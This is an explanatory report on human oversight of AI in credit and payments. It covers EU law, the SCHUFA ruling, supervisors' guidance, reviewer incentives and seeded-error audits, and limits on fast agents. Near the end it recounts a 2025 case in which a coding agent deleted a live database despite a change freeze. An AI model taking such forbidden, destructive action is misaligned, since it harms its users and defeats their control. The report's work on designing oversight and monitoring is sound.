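The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but not systems that detect financial fraud. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. The high-risk list does not cover invoice processing, demand forecasts, stock orders or loans to companies, so the manufacturer's payment system would fall outside it. If the ECB's proposal on simple scoring models succeeds, many lenders' existing scorecards would also fall outside it.

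Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
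- stop the system.

Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs and carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. Beyond these duties, the bank can largely organise the work as it likes.

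| Part of a structured oversight role | What Articles 14 and 26 require |
|---|---|
| Named people | Yes, the deployer must assign oversight to individuals |
| Authority | Yes, including the ability to override the output |
| Training | Yes, but with no set content or length |
| Defined cases | Not specified |
| Protected time | Not mentioned, though "necessary support" could include it |
| Records | System logs, but no explicit duty to record a reviewer's reasons |
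| Measured results | No explicit duty to measure how many errors reviewers catch |

The Act therefore requires about half of what a structured role involves. It sets no minimum time for a review. If a bank trained a clerk, gave the clerk power to overrule the score and then assigned 200 applications a day, a regulator who objected would have to argue that the clerk lacked "necessary support" or that the bank had ignored the provider's instructions.

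Legal scholars at KU Leuven found similar gaps. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) write that human oversight might contribute to fairness by correcting bias and error, making someone accountable, and bringing empathy to unusual circumstances. They conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. Their reasons include the way it divides duties between provider and deployer, and its lack of provisions on how an organisation should arrange oversight or how long it should last. For example, a software company can build an override button, but only the bank can give its staff time to decide when to press it.

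The duty concerning automation bias is also modest, because it covers only awareness of the bias, not its effect on decisions. In the Commission's experiment with bankers and personnel staff, warning participants about the discriminatory AI did not make its advice less influential than the fair AI's.

The Act requires a four-eyes check only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and it has no similar rule for credit. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

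### Decisions based solely on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

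There are three exceptions. A firm may automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that qualifies for the contract or consent exception can therefore automate its loan decisions and provide a human reviewer only for applicants who ask.

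The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a reviewer, because Article 22 does not apply if a person really makes the decision. In guidelines revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities warned firms not to fabricate human involvement to avoid the rule. They said the oversight must be meaningful and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, treating a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

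### What the SCHUFA ruling decided

The leading case on Article 22 concerned SCHUFA, a credit bureau that produces credit scores. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the assessment, the bureau explained its method only in general terms and withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

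The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not use the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation from the bureau, and the lender usually would not know how the score had been calculated.

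The court did not decide how much a bank employee must do for the bank's own decision to fall outside Article 22. On a broad reading, the court looked at how much influence the score had in practice, so Article 22 still applies if the employee almost always follows the score. On a narrower reading, the ruling closes a gap that arises when one company calculates the score and another uses it, and offers little guidance on a bank that scores applicants itself and has its own staff decide. Corrêa and colleagues cite SCHUFA as a case in which the court linked human intervention to fairness, but the court did not describe what an adequate reviewer would do.

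The broad reading is more persuasive on nominal reviewers. If a credit bureau's score counts as a decision because lenders nearly always follow it, it would make little sense to let a bank avoid the same rule by having a clerk approve whatever its own software recommends. The data protection authorities' warning about fabricated involvement also supports this reading.

The legal test concerns how strongly the software's score determines the result, not what share of its errors the reviewer catches. An employee who overrode one score in five at random would make the bank's decisions less dependent on the software but also less accurate. If the model were excellent, an employee who studied every file and agreed with it 99% of the time could appear to be approving its scores without review.

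### The data protection supervisor's guidance

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Oversight is meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions instead of being a formality. It is effective when it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer. By these definitions, a firm would need evidence about results before it could claim that its oversight is either meaningful or effective.

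The guidance lists 12 assumptions as flawed. One is that a decision is no longer automated once a person supervises the system. Others are that reviewers have the authority to decide, that they know what to do, and that people and machines work better together. It also warns against assuming that a system will hand over control in unusual cases. The manufacturer's invoice system, for example, did not hand over control in such a case.

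The EDPS recommendations go further than the AI Act. They call for organisations to give reviewers enough time, decent working conditions and adequate training, and not to use them as scapegoats when the system fails. The EDPS also suggests auditing, checking samples of decisions and collecting feedback from the people affected. However, the document expressly offers no legal interpretation, and the EDPS does not supervise commercial banks. A bank would not break the law merely by ignoring the advice on review time.

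### Financial supervisors in 2026

The most detailed recent advice for financial firms comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. Its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) describes several forms of oversight, from human approval of every decision to a "kill switch" that halts the system. It recommends choosing among them based on risk and technical feasibility.

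Several of the FSB's suggestions would help turn informal checking into a structured role. It suggests that firms reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, record overrides and look for patterns in them, and assess whether the reviewers are effective. It also suggests that staff who did not help build a system monitor it after launch. For AI agents that handle money, it suggests human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a set value, and limits on direct access to payment systems.

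The draft also recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations. This is sensible, but approval rates alone are not enough to identify rubber-stamping. If an agent is wrong once in 200 cases, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of its recommendations, only half a percentage point less than a clerk who approves everything without reading it.

The draft also proposes adapting personnel controls to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", which may work against good review. Clear identities and access limits for agents are useful, but calling an AI an employee lowered some managers' catch rate in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues.

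In *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, Devin, an individual respondent, objected that human oversight might be "nominal rather than evidential". He wanted firms that rely on human review as verification to preserve the basis for it. In the invoice example, the firm would record that the accountant opened the procurement system and saw "pending", as well as that she held the payment. Devin also warned that an AI monitoring another AI may fail in the same way.

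The FSB published the final version of its voluntary AI practices on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), human oversight remains one of the 12 practices, to be applied in proportion to each system's risk, complexity and autonomy. The revisions added material on agents and documentation, among other subjects.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that Bank of England and FSB officials doubted case-by-case review and considered it more important to retain overall accountability. On 30 June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking conference that relying on a person to check every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed (*Agents of change*,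 Breeden, 2026). She was speaking about agents that trade or make payments, not about a loan officer with 30 minutes for each applicant.

Firms had raised the same problem with the Bank of England, whose *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop and that several participants thought traditional ways of validating models could not continue unchanged. The February *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members of an expert group run by the Bank and the FCA also expected the idea to come under strain. However, according to the June minutes, a workshop still included a human in the loop among the features that can help make generative AI explainable and transparent, along with adversarial testing and auditable records of decisions.

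Other countries also combine oversight of the system with review of its output. In 2011, US bank regulators introduced a standard called "effective challenge" in their guidance on model risk, meaning critical analysis of a model by objective, informed people who can get it changed. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence. These conditions resemble those of a structured oversight role, but these reviewers examine the model instead of each loan.

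US brokers must already supervise their business whatever technology they use. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, warned about AI agents that act without human validation and advised firms to consider where a person should be in the loop. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that make boards and senior management responsible for AI risk. The guidelines also call for an inventory of AI uses, an assessment of how much each one matters, and controls that include human oversight.

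### A reviewer for each decision or an executive for the system

The argument for a reviewer on each decision is strongest when an error seriously harms one person. A lender's average default rate can look excellent while its software refuses applicants like the German man with the severance payment. A reviewer can hear his explanation and correct the decision before it takes effect. The EDPS considers this the most consequential stage for oversight because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. Holding an executive responsible for the system may improve it later, but will not necessarily get this applicant his loan.

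One argument for holding executives responsible is that they control things a reviewer cannot change. The accounts clerk did not set the approval limit, write the AI's instructions, choose what appears on the screen or decide how many invoices to clear before Friday, but an executive can change all of these and can also suspend the system. Similarly, the Citi trader could not have installed the missing automatic limit while placing the order. Holding executives responsible also makes it harder for a firm to blame the last employee who clicked "approve", and it remains possible when an agent acts too often for anyone to check each step.

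Britain already has a legal basis for this approach. Under its Senior Managers Regime, senior managers at financial firms have written responsibilities, and regulators can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. What counts as reasonable for AI is less clear. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practices and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision and testing programmes. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, responded that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. The gap described in Rundle's *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) is in the accountability of the executives themselves.

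Executives also need to know what their systems are doing, which is difficult when few firms understand their suppliers' AI in depth. An executive who fears punishment could improve the system, but could also add signatures that would look good in an investigation. Holding executives responsible is therefore a weak safeguard unless someone measures whether the reviews and automatic limits work.

The two approaches can be used together, and the main practical question is which cases deserve a person's time. Article 22's right to human intervention suggests one answer, which is to review a decision when the applicant asks. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 automated decisions a month and has 50 hours of staff time for review. Staff would have 18 seconds per case if they checked every decision, but 20 minutes if they checked only the cases of 150 rejected applicants who asked for a review.

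The longer reviews would give staff time to read documents and telephone applicants, but they would miss people who were wrongly rejected and did not know they could object. They would also miss nearly all the bad loans the software approved, because few borrowers object to being approved.

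## What a structured oversight role needs

Each trial in a working firm tested one or two parts of human oversight, such as the freedom to override or the reasons shown on the screen. None tested a complete role, so the case for a complete role rests on evidence about its parts, some of which have much better support than others.

| Element of the role | Best support | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
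| Selecting cases where people know more than the software | Trials in firms | Overrides helped most where the software had little data |
| Showing the evidence behind the AI's answer | Trials in firms | Reasons and extra facts together made decisions more accurate |
| Freedom to override | Trials in firms | It helped suppliers who give credit but cost a car-parts retailer money |
| Enough time for each case | Experiment and records | Reviewers leaned on AI more under time pressure, and loan officers did worse in busy hours |
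| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments outside finance | It reduced over-reliance in some tasks |
| Pay and targets | Experiments and records | Sales targets did harm, and bonuses had mixed results |
| Feedback on results | Records | Managers changed their behaviour, but nobody measured whether each decision improved |
| Escalation | Interviews | Bank staff pass unclear cases to analysts with real authority |
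| Power to stop the system | Incident reports | Staff without clear instructions stopped too late |
| Audits of accepted outputs | Simulation | Checking only flagged cases left many errors in place |
| Seeded errors as an incentive | Theory | They could keep reviewers working when real errors are rare |
| Reason codes and unaided practice | Expert opinion | No study here measured their effect |

### Which cases reach the reviewer

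Firms should send reviewers the cases in which a person probably has information the software lacks, as the car-parts merchants did about new products. Software can pick out some of these cases, such as that of a borrower with less than a year of accounts. Front-line staff have to report others, such as that of the German customer with the severance payment.

Large cases also deserve attention because errors in them cost more, as do cases with low AI confidence, where errors are more common. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends a similar approach for whole models, with more rigorous oversight of those that matter most to a bank.

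A reviewer who sees only flagged cases will never find the errors that the software makes confidently. In Chohlas-Wood's food-aid simulation, checking only the cases flagged by a weak AI brought 17 jurisdictions below the error limit, compared with 25 when staff also searched unflagged cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out, in a discussion of public services, that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on their competence. The reviewer therefore also needs a random sample of the unflagged cases.

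### The evidence packet

Lonkar's November 2026 proposal for financial document recognition describes in detail what a reviewer should see. In an invented example, software reads a bank statement and records a 480,000-rupee payroll payment as money coming in. The reviewer receives a compact *evidence packet* with everything needed to check that value.

| Item in the packet | Payroll example |
|---|---|
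| Value the software proposes | +480,000.00 |
| Exact text on the page | (480,000.00) |
| Location | An image of that part of the page, with coordinates |
| Conversion rule | Parentheses mean a negative amount |
| Place in the table | Debit column |
| Confidence | A score for this value, not for the whole document |
| Consistency check | Failed, because the account balance fell |

The balance before the payment was 2,610,250 rupees. If the money had come in, the next balance would have been 3,090,250, but the statement shows 2,130,250. The reviewer can see that the software read the digits correctly and got the sign wrong. The reviewer then confirms the value, corrects it or escalates it, and the accounting system can't post the entry until someone resolves the problem.

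The proposed system also *fails closed*, meaning it sends a case to review or quarantine when something is missing. A failed sum, an unknown currency, a timeout or a critical value with no supporting text would stop automatic processing.

Lonkar did not test the packet on reviewers. The general idea has better support. Law students checked debt cases faster and more accurately when an assistant linked each answer to the court file. But a packet built from the document alone would not have helped the manufacturer in the invoice example, because the word "pending" was in the procurement system. Lonkar leaves the release of payments to a firm's existing approval controls. The manufacturer would have to add the approval status to the packet and take it directly from the procurement system, so that a mistake in the AI's summary could not hide it.

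### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on software security, recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. It cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs of this kind reduced over-reliance. The paper also proposes that people who see the machine's verdict first will tend to miss the same errors as the machine, but nobody has tested this directly.

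Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice does not stop reviewers from being influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates, then revised them with AI advice, moving about halfway towards the AI's figure on average. Experts who rated teaching videos in *EduPanel* (2026) were less willing to change their minds. They changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's rating was wrong and 17% where it was right. Sticking to a first judgment protects reviewers from bad advice but also keeps them from using good advice.

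Judging first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the case without help. A firm could reserve it for the random sample. For each of those cases, the firm could then compare the AI's decision with a human decision that the AI had not influenced.

This would also help with the objection that reviewers lose their skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that when automation is reliable, people intervene less often, in harder cases, and with less practice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes scheduling regular work without the AI and measuring how many deliberately planted errors reviewers find on their own. This seems sensible, but the paper offers no evidence on how much practice is enough.

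### Time, authority and blame

No study establishes how long a reviewer needs to check a loan or an invoice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathologists moved further towards the AI's answer under time pressure. The Chinese lender's officers also made worse decisions during busy hours. A firm can time competent reviewers on a set of past cases and use the results to decide how many cases to send them. If the deadline is shorter than the time a competent review takes, asking for approval adds very little scrutiny.

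Reviewers also need to know when they may override the AI, since neither a total ban nor unlimited freedom would have suited the car-parts retailer. In 1997 the OCC, which supervises US national banks, criticised banks for overriding credit scores too often and for having information systems that made the scores hard to monitor. A workable rule is to allow an override when the reviewer can name a fact the AI lacked, a policy it misapplied or a contradiction in its reasons. *The Power of Disagreement* supports the last of these grounds. A reviewer who feels uneasy but can't name any of these grounds can escalate the case.

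Some people object that a named reviewer is just someone to blame. In a February 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux cited Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure. His example was an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been streaming a television show and took all the blame. Laux called the streaming an absolute neglect of the job, but he also asked why the driver could have a phone in the car and why anyone had designed such a boring job.

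The objection holds for many existing reviewers, including the clerk who approved the $38,000 invoice. The remedy is to hold reviewers responsible for following the procedure and executives responsible for the conditions they control. Gaube and colleagues provide a template in which a firm writes down each overseer's authority, duties, decision thresholds and escalation procedures, which makes gaps easier to spot. The firm fills it in separately for case review, system monitoring and legal compliance.

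At least one reviewer on duty should be able to pause the system without asking for permission. Reviewers also need clear instructions on when to pause it, which Knight Capital's staff lacked. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends practising the stop and recording how long it takes. A practice run may also reveal that nobody can do the work by hand while the system is off.

### Pay that does not reward quick approval

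Paying reviewers for accurate results seems reasonable, but it works poorly when the AI is nearly always right. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of catching an error, and this effort costs the reviewer e²/2. If the firm pays R for each correct result, effort increases the reviewer's pay only when the AI is wrong. The reviewer's best choice is therefore

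e = p·R

To get an effort of 0.7 when the AI is wrong 4% of the time, the firm has to pay 17.5 per result, in the same units as the cost of effort. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the payment rises to 70. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work avoids this problem, even if it includes random spot checks.

Their solution is to plant errors in a share s of the cases and pay a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects. Effort then depends on the planted errors:

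e = s·b

If the firm plants errors in 5% of cases and pays a bonus of 14 for each one caught, the reviewer's effort stays at 0.7 however accurate the AI becomes. Reviewers in this model care only about money and effort, and they never make a correct output wrong. A real reviewer could earn more by objecting to everything, so the firm would also have to include correct cases and deduct money for wrong changes.

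Experiments on people give less reason for confidence. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) asked 180 online participants to identify distorted images with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were split into three groups with the same maximum pay. One group earned money only for correct answers. Another earned part of its pay as a bonus for solving any image correctly without taking the AI's suggestion. The third could earn such a bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence.

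| Pay scheme | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people were better than the AI | Images completed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus on low-confidence images | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus helped where human judgment was most useful, but the overall gain was only one percentage point and people worked more slowly. The general bonus encouraged participants to game the system, and they often chose to "solve" an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer to collect the money. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Raters without AI help were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one.

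The evidence that bad targets do harm is stronger than the evidence that bonuses help. Pressure to approve loans was associated with worse decisions at the Chinese lender, even after its 2024 change gave loan quality equal weight. A firm should probably remove targets for speed and approvals before it tries bonuses.

### Measuring the reviewer's work

In Lonkar's proposal, the review log records the document, the version of every model and rule, the AI's output, the reason the case reached a person, and the reviewer's action, time and reason. It also records any later correction. Each reason has a short code so that the firm can count how often it occurs.

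Reviewers should give a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. Another person can check a reason such as "Agreed: income matches bank statements", but has nothing specific to check if the reviewer only writes "approved". Recording reasons as codes also makes it easier to see which problems recur. Because a reviewer can select the same code every time without looking at the documents, the log should also record which documents the reviewer opened.

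Because the log misses errors that nobody noticed, the firm also needs three other measurements:

- **Seeded errors**, mixed with correct cases, measure the catch rate and the false override rate.
- **Audits of accepted outputs** estimate how many real errors remain. Someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer or the reviewer's decision works through a random sample.
- **Feedback on outcomes** tells reviewers which of their decisions turned out well. For loans, a colleague's recheck can provide some feedback within a week, long before repayment does.

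Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make seeded errors. The firm can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers, or reuse real AI mistakes that people have already corrected. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as tests. The firm has to remove every seeded error before it reaches a customer or the accounts.

The choice of planted errors strongly affects how many a reviewer catches. Experts in *EduPanel* objected to 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points and to 55% when it was off by four. If a firm changed the difficulty of its tests from month to month, it could conclude that a reviewer had improved when the test had only become easier.

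*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends comparing a reviewer's override rate with the AI's measured error rate. If the AI is wrong in 5% of a reviewer's cases, the chance that 100 cases in a row contain no error is 0.6%, so 100 straight approvals would suggest that the reviewer is missing errors. The comparison reveals little when errors are much rarer.

### A role for a lender with 2,000 recommendations a month

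Suppose a lender to small businesses receives 2,000 AI recommendations a month to approve or reject loans. The numbers here are illustrative. The lender appoints two experienced underwriters as reviewers, who report to the head of credit risk, not to the sales team or the team that maintains the AI.

The lender first has to define a wrong recommendation. Repayment is a poor test of a single decision, so the lender counts a recommendation as wrong if two senior underwriters who review the full file independently would both reverse it under the written lending policy.

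| Work | Cases a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans above $100,000 | 90 | 30 | 45 |
| Low confidence, contradictory reasons or unusual facts | 210 | 20 | 70 |
| Rejected applicants who ask for a review | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Random sample of the rest | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Test cases, half with seeded errors | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Rechecks by another underwriter | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Escalated cases | 20 | 30 | 10 |
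| Training, feedback and the monthly report | – | – | 15 |
| **Total** | | | **200** |

The first five rows take each reviewer just under four hours a day. Reviewers spend the rest of their time underwriting loans by hand to stay in practice. The other 1,600 recommendations take effect without individual review, subject to any legal duties.

The job description sets out these terms:

| Term | What the lender provides |
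|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewers can approve, reject or change a loan without permission, and can pause the AI for one loan product |
| Grounds for an override | A fact the AI lacked, a policy it misapplied or a contradiction in its reasons |
| Evidence | The application, bank statements, credit file, notes of calls and the AI's reasons, with links to the originals |
| Order of work | In the random sample, reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer |
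| Time | The minutes are an average for planning, and unfinished cases wait instead of going through |
| Pay | Fixed salary, with no targets for speed, approvals or overrides |
| Training | Two days, followed by a test on 40 past cases |
| Responsibility | Reviewers answer for following the procedure, and the head of credit risk answers for staffing, case selection and results |

The training test matters because, as Laux noted in the podcast, a firm can give someone two sheets of instructions and record the training as done without learning whether the instructions work.

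A reviewer who can't decide sends the case to the credit manager, who replies within one working day. The manager sees the file but not the reviewer's opinion, so the manager has to form an independent view. If reviewers find three similar errors in a week, they notify the head of credit risk and the AI team. If the errors could harm many applicants, a reviewer pauses the AI for that product at once, and the head of credit risk decides when to restart it.

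If the product accounts for 300 applications a month, or about 15 a day, and each takes 40 minutes by hand, pausing adds ten hours of staff work a day. The lender should decide in advance who will do this work or how long applicants can wait.

The monthly report goes to the executive responsible for lending. It separates low-side overrides, which treat the applicant better than the algorithm did, from high-side overrides, which treat the applicant worse. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023) uses these terms.

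| Measure | This month |
|---|---|
| Real cases reviewed | 400 of 2,000 |
| Low-side overrides | 34 |
| High-side overrides | 22 |
| Seeded errors corrected | 10 of 15 |
| Correct test cases wrongly changed | 1 of 15 |
| Overrides that a second underwriter supported | 11 of 15 |
| Agreements that a second underwriter supported | 14 of 15 |
| Wrong recommendations in the random sample | 2 of 60 |
| Average time on a flagged case | 19 minutes |
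| Most common reason for an override | One-off income that the AI ignored (9 cases) |
| Time to pause the AI in the latest drill | 6 minutes |
| Defaults on loans from a year ago | Shown separately for overrides and agreements |

One month provides too little data to judge a reviewer. Correcting 10 of 15 seeded errors is consistent with a true catch rate of 38% to 88%. If the reviewers corrected 120 of 180 over a year, the range would narrow to about 60–73%. Two errors in the random sample suggest about 53 among the 1,600 unreviewed recommendations, but the true number could be between 7 and about 180. The nine cases of one-off income may be the most useful finding in the first report, because the AI team can fix that problem straight away.

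At $60 an hour, the 200 hours cost $12,000 a month. Spending 20 minutes on every recommendation would take 667 hours. Suppose the 400 reviewed cases contain 60 wrong recommendations, and the reviewers correct 42 of them but wrongly change 14 correct ones, leaving the lender with 28 fewer errors. If both kinds of error cost the same, the role pays for itself when an error costs more than about $430. Errors that expensive are plausible for business loans but not for a shop's weekly shampoo order, where an occasional audit might be enough.

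### Whether software would check better

The lender could also ask whether it needs people for this work. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues had a much lower catch rate than the best system, at 42%, but the documents were too different for a fair comparison.

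Litvak did not measure how many correct passages the systems flagged, so combining them may also have added many false alarms. In the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Such omissions matter in finance too, since a loan file may look fine because it leaves out a lawsuit.

AI checkers also differ widely in how many errors they find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on astrophysics and machine-learning papers with planted errors. The strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtle errors, while two AI reviewers built for machine-learning papers found less than 3% of all errors, even in their own field. Before relying on a checker, a firm should test it on errors the firm has planted.

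Using one AI to check another works less well if both make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining different models made code more reliable, but the gain was less than half what it would have been if the models' errors had been independent. Fixed rules avoid this problem for anything a firm can state exactly, such as a payment limit, but they can't show whether the limit is right.

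The objection is therefore strong for routine checking. Software should compare every figure with its source and apply every fixed limit before a person sees the case. The lender could give its AI checker the same 30 test cases as its reviewers each month. If the software catches more errors of some kind without raising more false objections, the lender should let it check for those errors and give the reviewers other work. People would still be useful for learning facts that aren't in the file, and somebody has to set the lending policy and answer for it.

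### When agents act faster than people can approve

An AI agent that makes hundreds of payments an hour leaves no time for the lender's 20-minute reviews. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes making the human decision earlier. An accountable person sets an *action envelope*, a list of actions the agent may take alone and the limits on them. People check a sample of these actions afterwards. Any action outside the envelope needs approval first, and if it can't wait for approval, the agent may not take it.

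The most important criterion is whether the firm can undo the action. The paper's other criteria are how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone must act, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence what the agent sees. A bank transfer is hard to recover once sent, but a firm can make payments reversible by holding them for a day. The manufacturer, for example, could let its agent schedule payments of up to $5,000 to existing suppliers, with a daily limit of $50,000 and a 24-hour hold. If every payment on one day were wrong and nobody noticed, the manufacturer would lose at most $50,000.

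The limits have to be in software that the agent can't change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The user recovered the data from a stored copy. The company's remedies included keeping the agent away from live data and adding a mode that lets it plan but not act.

Under this arrangement, the accountant would spend less time approving payments and more time auditing samples, investigating unusual patterns and proposing tighter or looser limits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that at high volumes, sampling within firm limits will catch more errors than approving every action. This is plausible because attention fades, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis that still needs an experiment.

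US banks have little official guidance on how to set such limits. Regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

A firm can begin cautiously even without such guidance. Lonkar recommends starting in *shadow mode*, where the system's outputs have no effect, then moving to human-assisted use and automating a few low-risk tasks. Before an agent could spend any money, shadow mode would show how often it would have exceeded its limits.

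People who supervise fast agents will also need software to help them notice trouble. Laux compared this to a hall of mirrors, because the overseer depends on one technology to watch another. A daily spending limit and a stop switch that work without AI would still protect the firm if both the agent and its monitoring software were wrong.
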